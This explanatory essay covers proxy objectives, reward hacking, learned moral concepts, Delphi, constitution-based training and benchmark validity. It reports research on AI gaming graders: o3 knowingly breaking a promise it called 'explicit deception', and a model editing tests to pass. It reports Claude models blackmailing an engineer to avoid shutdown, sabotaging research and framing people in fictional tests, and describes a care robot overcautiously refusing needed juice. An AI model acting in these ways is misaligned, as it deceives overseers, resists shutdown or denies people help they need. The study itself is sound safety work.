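Suppose a system has 10 units of caution, perhaps processing time, to divide between preventing vehicle damage (*v*) and preventing injury to pedestrians (*p*). The true value is √*v* + √*p*, so each extra unit spent on either goal adds less than the one before. But the system maximises only √*v*. It starts with 3 units on each goal and 4 unused.

| Stage | *v* | *p* | System's score, √*v* | True value, √*v* + √*p* |
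|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| Spare units all go to vehicles | 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| Two units move from pedestrians to vehicles | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Nearly everything goes to vehicles | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| Everything goes to vehicles | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The score rises at every stage. The true value also rises while the system is using up the spare units, so the designer has good reason to trust the score. The last tenth of a unit does the most damage for its size, since it adds less than 0.02 to the score and takes 0.32 from the pedestrians' side.

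Optimising can make a system better or worse, depending on where it started. If the system had started with 1 unit on each, the true value would have risen from 2 to 3.16. Optimising for a definition that leaves out pedestrians can therefore still improve a very bad system.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, people value *L* attributes of the world and more of any attribute is better, but limited resources mean they can't have unlimited amounts of everything. A robot's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

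They show that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The proof is that if any caution were still going to pedestrians, the robot could raise its score by moving a little of it to vehicles, so the score would not yet be at its maximum.

That alone does not make the final state bad. Their main theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of value *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than *u*. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimisation will end below any level of value you choose. In the caution example, *p* can't go below zero, so the loss is limited.

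Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes as they were. With *p* held at 3, the system stops at 7 and 3, for a true value of 4.38. The best possible value is 4.47, from 5 units on each. But the robot then has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for the designer to keep changing the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. With 7 units of caution on vehicles and 3 on pedestrians, a little more caution around pedestrians is worth about 50% more than the same amount around vehicles, so she should switch the system to maximising √*p* and stop it at 5 and 5. If she returns too late, all 10 units will be on pedestrians and the true value will be 3.16 again. The remedy works only if the system changes things slowly enough for her to react, doesn't reduce the omitted attributes when that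 gains nothing, and doesn't stop her from changing its objective.

### Does this describe a car?

The assumption that the objective is incomplete clearly holds for cars, but the assumption that attributes trade off against each other holds only some of the time. A car that swerves away from a lorry may have to swerve towards a cyclist, but braking usually protects both the car and the cyclist. A car that minimised only vehicle damage would stay parked and pose no danger to pedestrians. The omitted attribute that fell to its minimum would be the passenger's journey. Pedestrians are at risk once the designer adds progress to the objective but still omits pedestrian safety.

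A car can optimise only within limits. Its planner compares a restricted set of paths over a short stretch of road, and its brakes and tyres restrict the options further. Training in simulation comes closer to unlimited optimisation, because the software can try millions of variations and keep whatever scores best.

The objective does not stay fixed either, since companies update their software. But Uber changed its definition of an emergency only after its car had killed someone, too late for the second remedy to help. The harm from one crash is also limited, although a company may install the same faulty objective in thousands of cars. The theorem about unlimited loss therefore has little bearing on a single car. The simpler result about omitted attributes is still a reasonable warning wherever a trade-off exists.

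### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true value. Write *J*₁ for the true value and *J*₂ for the proxy's score. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

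"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward is unhackable, because a plan that scores higher is never worse for her. If she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much to her. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here only if together they are worth no more than each room left in.

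Treating unequal things as equal can also go wrong. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the owner just counts clean rooms. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 and cleaning the kitchen scores 1, even though the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two together are worth only 2.5. A crash count has the same flaw, since preventing two dented bumpers scores higher than preventing one death.

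Even the proxy that looked safe, which rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on average one day in ten, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The attic robot averages 0.1 under the proxy and the kitchen robot scores 0, but the owner gets ten times as much value from the kitchen robot.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true value does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Mixing policies at random produces almost every score in between, so any other disagreement allows a pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

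The result is less alarming for a planner that chooses from a fixed list of paths. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that for any finite list of policies that aren't all equivalent, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. But the proof constructs this proxy from the true reward function, which the designer doesn't have.

They also admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if some brilliant policy scores badly on it, even if no search would ever find that policy. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, in which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy gives a worse true result than some base policy, such as typical human driving. With its starting allocation as the base, the caution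 system is hacking if it began at 3 and 3 but not if it began at 1 and 1.

Reward hacking is common in experiments but not inevitable. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues found it in five of nine settings with a deliberately faulty proxy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict the available policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that don't optimise a reward.

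Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the danger comes from a system's competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will just fall over, which is useless but harmless. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe, because the designer could never supply enough information to make the objective safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, as stopping at 7 and 3 does in the caution example.

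A car's planner is far less capable than that. Its designers can also score actions directly, for example by forbidding the car to pass a school bus with flashing lights, whatever outcome the planner predicts.

### Literal wishes

Before these proofs, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, that a powerful optimiser would do terrible things with a literal instruction. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't reach her. You have an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes some futures more probable than others. It can't take instructions in English, so you set it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The building explodes and throws her body clear.

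A person's distance from a burning building describes past rescues well, since the people firefighters saved are generally outside. It fails as a target because an explosion that throws someone out of the building also increases that distance.

One objection, which seems right, is that ordinary rescues are far more common than explosions, so a device that nudged the odds only slightly would probably produce a rescue. This supports gentle optimisation rather than literal instructions. Skalse and colleagues mention one such method, the "quantilizer", which picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best.

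In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this sort of failure "perverse instantiation". A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) applies the argument to moral theories. A summary from Santa Clara University gives the example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure and minimise pain. A "superoptimizer" with that aim might hook everybody up to machines that supply constant pleasant experiences. This example is more troubling for machine ethics than the burning building because philosophers have worked on the theory for centuries, while the owner of the Outcome Pump had only a few seconds.

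A natural objection is that any system capable of exploiting a gap in a definition could also work out what we meant. Language models have made this objection much stronger. If you ask a chatbot how to get your mother out of a burning building, it will tell you to call the fire brigade, not to blow the building up, although an explosion would also get her out.

Yudkowsky replies that he always expected a superintelligence to understand human wishes well, and that the hard part is making it care about them. People often understand what someone wants without caring about it themselves. A pupil may know that her teacher wants her to learn French and still memorise only the phrases that will be in the exam.

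I think the reply rebuts the idea of a brilliant machine that can't understand ordinary speech. But it doesn't reassure us about a conventional planner, which has a cost function and no understanding of why anyone wrote it. For systems that do understand, the question is what training makes them pursue, which researchers can now test.

### Models that aim at the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a language model's answers, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate their grader deliberately, but warned that later models might do so.

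In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had learned to pursue the grader's approval instead of what their developers wanted. They call this "reward-seeking". It is hard to detect because a model that pursues approval behaves identically to one that pursues the developers' aim whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

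Researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task and had it promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

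| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was very dishonest unless it had learned that honesty would score well, in which case it was very honest. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues admit they picked for effect, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, called its own plan "explicit deception", and went ahead. It understood the developers' wishes but acted against them, which is the distinction Yudkowsky was drawing.

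The pattern also appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training progressed. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and the leadership, with no grader involved. This makes it less likely that the later versions were simply more responsive to the invented documents.

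Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that passed programming tests by editing the tests. Switching which style the grader was supposed to favour shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew less, from 2 points to 15.

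Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other organisations. METR, which evaluates AI models, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

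The o3 result has important limits. It comes from a single training run without safety training, so it doesn't show how often the finished product would break a promise. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The method also needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably, and a model that realised someone had planted the documents might hide its tendencies.

None of these experiments involved driving. But suppose a company trained a driving model with a grader that deducted points for passing too close to pedestrians. The model might learn to give pedestrians room everywhere, or only where it predicted the grader would check. Its driving would be the same in every graded test either way, and the company could not find out which behaviour it had learned by improving the definition of "too close".

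## Can a machine learn moral concepts instead of being given definitions?

People usually learn what "harm" means from examples rather than from a definition. A child hears adults use the word about various cases and then applies it to new ones. If software could do the same, it would learn the concept from people's judgments, or from principles written in ordinary language, and designers would not have to decide in advance whether harm means damaged vehicles or broken legs.

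Some philosophers also doubt that anyone could write the kind of definition that engineers want.

### Do moral concepts have a shape?

Some philosophers think that moral concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the things a moral concept applies to share no pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms. Lying, killing and breaking a promise can all be wrong, but they have no obvious physical feature in common. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, traces the idea to John McDowell, who argued in 1981 that however many instances of a moral concept we describe in non-moral terms, those terms may give us no way to group only those instances together. Someone who didn't already understand the concept could study every instance on the list and still not know whether the concept applies to the next case.

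Jonathan Dancy reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that reasons depend on context. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it on one occasion and a reason not to on another. On the road, hard braking protects a child ahead but endangers a motorcyclist close behind. This dependence on context does not rule out principles, since a long enough principle could list the circumstances in which each feature counts.

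Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that any concept people can learn must have a pattern. According to Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012), they argue that people with finite minds learn "wrong" from a finite number of examples, yet go on to apply it to new cases. They take the best explanation to be that the examples share something learners can recognize, even if they can't say what it is. This pattern need not be a single feature. Wittgenstein pointed out that nothing is common to all games, but if some games have feature A, others have B and the rest have C, then every game has "A or B or C".

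Tsu defends shapelessness by offering other explanations of how people learn. Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn the properties of typical examples, which would explain why they recognize a robin as a bird faster than they recognize a penguin as one. John Horty thinks people learn defaults, such as "birds fly", and when to drop them.

Either explanation may be right about people, but an engineer could implement either one. A program can store typical examples and measure how far a new case is from them, or it can apply a default with exceptions. If such a program took only non-moral inputs and got every case right, it would itself be the kind of pattern that supposedly does not exist.

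McDowell's own explanation is a more serious threat, because he thought that competent users of a concept share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what. Tsu's example is a grown man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese onlooker would recognise this as filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common and still not know why the concept applied.

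Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and the strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that it may be true for all we know. He also suspects that shapelessness has little to do with morality, since "pain" may be just as shapeless in physical terms. A weaker version of the thesis holds only that no non-moral pattern is part of a moral word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this version, someone could still discover such a pattern by studying the cases.

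The disagreement has practical consequences for a car, because its designers need a way to get from the positions and speeds its sensors measure to "harm". If moral concepts are shapeless, there may be no complete way to do this, and nobody could finish GenEth's rule by adding clauses. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the pattern exists but could be much too long for anyone to write down. That would be a good reason to prefer learning, because a large neural network can store such a pattern.

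Dancy had defended his side in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) by suggesting that neural networks might show how somebody could learn right from wrong without moral rules. The philosopher Marcello Guarini later trained a small network on 59 cases in which Jack or Jill killed the other or let the other die, and tested it on 267 more. He gave the network no moral rules, but when he plotted its internal states, the permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly. He argues that "contributory" standards describe the network's behaviour well. Under such a standard, killing always counts against an action, though self-defence may outweigh it.

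A network can apparently learn something much like rules without anybody stating them. But Guarini built every case from two people, two acts, six motives and eight consequences, and that range is too narrow to settle whether moral cases in the real world follow a pattern.

### Delphi

The best-known attempt to learn everyday morality from examples is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Users typed in a situation and received a short verdict. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They took the judgments from existing collections, almost nine in ten from a single one.

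Delphi could take some account of context. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labelled driving a friend to the airport in the morning as considerate, but doing so without bringing a licence as irresponsible.

The main test compared Delphi's verdicts with crowdworkers' judgments that it had not seen in training. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, added some later models to the comparison, though all of them are now old:

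| System | Verdicts that matched the crowdworkers' |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in its prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI systems need explicit moral teaching, but part of the gap in the table may depend on whether a model had learned how the crowdworkers graded answers. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points when its prompt included examples, and it overtook GPT-4, which was given none. A few examples are unlikely to have improved its moral judgment that much, but it could easily have learned the grading from them. Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of its training data.

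The score also depends on how many moral categories the test distinguishes. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi was 94.5% accurate at separating bad actions from all others, but only 80.4% accurate when good actions also had to be separated from those that are up to the individual. Even three categories would not be enough for a planner, which needs a measure of how much worse it is to hit somebody than to splash them.

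Delphi received more than four million questions from the public. If its answers had differed from people's only as often as in the test, almost 290,000 would still have differed, and many visitors were trying to make it fail. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that they easily got racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal answers, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also classified spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

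In Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's developers admit that it also struggled with unlawful actions, such as running a red light. They say that being in a hurry should never make this acceptable, though an emergency might.

The training data also mixed different kinds of judgment. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's output was "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first is medical advice and the second is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues defend including a wide range of norms, because recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent line between morality and social convention. That defense may cover the coffee example, but it doesn't cover the soy milk example, because an allergy isn't a social convention.

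Researchers have mostly kept testing machines the way Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowdworkers or experts. Almost every paper used scenarios in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant details. Only one gave models raw information and left them to find those details.

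A car always has to detect the relevant details itself. The Uber car in Tempe needed to recognise that it was about to hit a pedestrian, not to learn that hitting one is bad. A system could score 100% on written dilemmas and still fail to recognise an imminent collision.

### From what people think to what is right

Kim and colleagues make the more basic objection that an argument whose premises only describe the world cannot validly reach a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. This would apply even if Delphi had matched every crowdworker. The fact that most people approve of something does not imply that it is right, just as the fact that few people are honest would not make dishonesty ethical.

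A designer could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values we observe in people. The argument would then be valid, but Kim and colleagues reject the premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. They discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It might have learned to jostle if it had watched people on a crowded New York street. It learned to be polite because its designers had chosen polite people for it to watch, so the ethics came from that choice and not from the observations. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics: Do Androids Dream of Being Good People?*, make a similar point about rewards. They argue that whoever decides which behaviour to reward already has a moral theory, even if it is unwritten.

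Kim and colleagues call GenEth "one of the better attempts" to avoid this mistake, but they don't think it succeeds, because it may simply assume that ethicists' intuitions tend to agree with valid moral principles. Nobody can check this without already knowing the valid principles, and anyone who knew them could put them straight into the machine. The assumption is also open to doubt because ethicists often disagree, irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and research has found that ethicists' intuitions are not very different from other people's.

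Alternatively, Anderson and Anderson may be relying on Ross's view that thoughtful people can perceive right and wrong directly, much as they perceive truths of logic. In that case, they aren't deriving an "ought" from an "is", because the ethicist perceives the "ought" directly. Kim and colleagues find such perception mysterious, and it doesn't help when two thoughtful people perceive different things.

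The best reply is that judgments can be evidence for a moral conclusion without proving it, just as a high temperature can be evidence of an infection. Jiang and colleagues appeal to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's moral judgments. He later argued that ethics must work "from both ends", so that we correct our judgments in light of principles, and our principles when they clash with judgments we cannot give up. Delphi's developers acknowledge that it supplies only the judgments.

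Kim and colleagues seem to need this method too. Their autonomy principle requires a driver to brake for a pedestrian even when braking will almost certainly kill five people in the minibus behind. Most people would take that as a reason to revise the principle, using their judgment about a case as evidence.

The judgments a machine learns from can be biased. Delphi's crowdworkers were mainly white, educated Americans, and a million more judgments from similar people would not reveal a prejudice they all shared.

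A designer can also state the missing moral premise openly and defend it, for example that people who share the road with a car should have a say in how it behaves around them. With that premise, a survey of what those people want can support a moral conclusion. Susan Anderson's case for consulting the public can take this form. This approach is easier to defend than copying whatever people do, but it needs limits on what a majority may choose, such as Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

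### Teaching the reasons

Developers of current language models loosely combine bottom-up and top-down approaches. A model learns moral words from an enormous amount of human writing, and the developer then trains it to follow written principles. Anthropic calls its principles for the model Claude a "constitution". Such a document can use "harm" without defining it as something a sensor could measure, so it does not need the non-moral pattern whose existence McDowell doubted. But how the model applies the principles then depends on how it has learned to use the word.

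Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe three stages of this training:

1. The model learns to predict the text of artificial documents about the constitution, and of stories in which AIs behave well.
2. It learns to imitate conversations in which an assistant responds well to difficult questions.
3. It practises in a wide range of situations through reinforcement learning.

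In fictional tests, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues were trying to fix these failures, which they attribute mainly to a gap in the safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email.

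The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar temptations. They compared this with other training sets for Claude Sonnet 4, measuring the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| What the extra training contained | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An assistant resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An assistant resisting them and reasoning about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
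| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An assistant advising users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right action, yet misbehaviour fell by only a third. Adding the reasons for the action reduced it far more. Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the examples with a preference model, a program that scores answers as a stand-in for human preferences, but the results were worse than 15%. The model had worked well enough on earlier cases, but they think it was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

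Training on the advice in the last row worked as well as training on the largest set of temptations, with about 1/28 of the text. The advice looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to discuss it. Training on advice also generalised better. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score on one of them.

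A released model had the same problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

Documents about the constitution also helped. In one experiment, these documents and stories about well-behaved AIs together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations.

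These results are encouraging for anyone who would rather teach a concept than define it, but they come from one company's tests of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from seeking reward if its training encouraged that.

In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Leaving this step out raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, so the most important ingredient was a model's own interpretation of the principles. If that model had interpreted "harm" as only physical injury, it would have written this interpretation into thousands of examples, and its successor would have learned it.

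### Written rules for robots

Robots need principles that cover physical objects as well as conversations. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether the models that control robots recognise undesirable situations. Its developers generated these situations from images of real scenes and from hospital injury reports. They also used software to draft "robot constitutions" from such material and amend the rules to add nuance. The best of these constitutions reached an alignment rate of 84.3% on the benchmark and scored higher than constitutions written by people.

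Learning moral concepts is a promising way to find rules that nobody would have thought of. But scoring a system with a single percentage can hide how serious its mistakes are, since leaving a sponge in the wrong cupboard and leaving a knife beside a toddler may each count as one error.

A robot may also go on learning after its designers have finished their work. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that no such robot can be fully aligned with a chosen set of values. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone affected. A short list of values leaves a lot open to interpretation, and a long one may contain conflicts. Values also change over time, and designers may fail to capture all the background assumptions and exceptions.

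Van Lier and colleagues would rather design robots the way people design playgrounds. A builder can't prevent every fall, but can limit how far children fall and choose what they land on. Similarly, a household robot could have a weak grip and a low top speed, which would limit the damage even if it had learned a completely mistaken concept of harm.

### When refusing does harm

Whether a system learns from examples or principles, somebody still has to score its behaviour by a proxy, such as agreement with crowdworkers for being right or a list of harm categories for harm. A model can then get a perfect score by avoiding everything on the list. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing people, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that it might still do harm in ways their tests do not detect.

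A model that refused every task would also score 0% on the blackmail test, just as a parked car doesn't run anyone over. Refusal is still a particularly tempting proxy for harmlessness because it is easy to recognise and usually looks safe.

Suppose a care robot has a rule against giving sugary drinks to a man with diabetes. His blood sugar drops too low, and he feels shaky and confused and asks for orange juice. He needs it because without sugar he may lose consciousness. The robot refuses and offers him water. A rater who checks the conversation against the rule gives the robot full marks.

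Some definitions of harm would give the same answer as the rater. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, refusing causes no harm if the default is to do nothing, no matter how ill the man becomes. The refusal counts as harmful only if the default is to bring the juice, and a designer who was thinking about high blood sugar is unlikely to have chosen that default.

Dropping the rule would not be much better, because on most afternoons the man may just be thirsty, and juice could push his blood sugar too high. The robot should find out which problem he has by asking how he feels or checking his glucose meter. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, only three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information.

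## How can anyone tell whether a definition is good enough?

Any rater who checks the care robot's refusal against its rule about sugary drinks would give it full marks, today and again next week. Social scientists call such a consistent measure reliable. But the man needed the juice, so the score is a poor guide to whether the robot avoided harm, which means the measure lacks construct validity.

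*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings together tests of construct validity from political science, education and psychology. It treats validity as a matter of degree, which people have to argue for with several kinds of evidence. The table applies four of the tests to a car that measures harm as vehicle damage.

| Test | What it asks | Harm as vehicle damage |
|---|---|---|
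| Coverage (content validity) | Does the measure include everything relevant to the concept, and nothing else? | No. It omits a pedestrian's injuries and includes the bumper of an empty car in a crash test |
| Agreement (convergent validity) | Do the scores rise and fall with other sound measures of the concept, such as hospital records? | Roughly, in crashes between cars, but probably not when a car hits a pedestrian |
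| Separation (discriminant validity) | Do the scores avoid tracking some different concept? | No. They track the price of the car, so a scratched Ferrari can outscore a broken leg |
| Consequences of use | What happens when people or machines act on the scores? | A planner may hit a pedestrian to spare the bumper |

Agreement between measures is the easiest test to misuse, because two measures with the same flaw will agree. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. It counts arrests as crimes, although police arrest some innocent people and miss many guilty ones. Its scores would probably still match those of other programs that count arrests the same way. Repair bills would likewise closely match insurers' payouts for the same cars.

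High overall agreement can also hide a failure in a small group of cases, such as the few crashes in which a car hits a pedestrian.

### When cost stood in for need

A widely used piece of American health care software had a hidden failure of this kind. Hospitals and insurers use such software to choose patients for "care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Need is hard to measure, so many of these tools predict each patient's medical costs instead. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

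*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination may be among the reasons. The program did not use race as an input, but it predicted cost accurately and therefore ranked Black patients as healthier than they were.

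Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at that point. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off to 46.5%.

They also trained three new programs in the same way, changing only what each one predicted:

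| What the program predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of the three from the first two columns of figures, but the choice nearly doubles the share of Black patients who get help.

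The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the program predicted an index of cost and health instead of cost alone, with the rest of it unchanged, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Healthcare Finance News quoted a statement calling the researchers' conclusions misleading because the cost score is only one input and the doctor's knowledge of the patient matters most. Doctors reviewed many of the patients, but 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. A difference that small could easily be chance. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

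Checking the program's predictions against actual costs would never have revealed the problem. An engineer who checks a planner's damage predictions only against repair bills would likewise overlook harm to pedestrians.

### What reviews of AI tests have found

Developers test language models for qualities such as "safety" and "reasoning" with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and "harmlessness" was one of the contested concepts. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured its concept, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These figures are approximate, because experts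 who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless because they lack validity or evidence of it. That goes too far, since a benchmark may be good even if nobody has published evidence of its validity.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether tests of the same concept ranked models in similar orders. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems. For refusal, bias and some other safety concepts, the tests often agreed weakly or not at all. Tests of ethics agreed more closely with tests of general capability than with one another, so a high ethics score may partly reflect general capability.

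BBQ, a popular bias test, includes a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. The model must say which of them is strong, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

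Models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise refusing harmless ones. A developer who tested only whether a model refuses harmful requests would never notice the care robot's mistake. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between tests doesn't prove the tests are bad, because a concept like safety may have several parts that vary independently.

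### Finding where a definition breaks

A single case can be enough to reject a definition, whereas correlations require a lot of data. Software could generate thousands of pairs of simulated crashes, pick out the pairs with similar repair bills but very different injuries, and show them to people. People would reject vehicle damage as a definition of harm after the first few pairs. Unlike GenEth, this search doesn't rely on somebody to think of the cases. But it can find only what the simulator represents, so if the simulator has no ambulances, the search will never find a case where a stopped car delays one.

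The method also needs fairly steady judgments. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate automated vehicles. The interviewers described two scenes in which somebody had to die, asked what the car should do, and then changed the details. Six avoided the question. Of the other 40, only 13 kept their original opinion in both scenes, and the rest changed at least one answer or became unsure.

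The interviewers deliberately pressed people on hard cases, so this doesn't mean that all moral judgments are that unstable. Hardly anyone would change their mind about the pedestrian and the bale of hay, so that case is a much better test of a definition.

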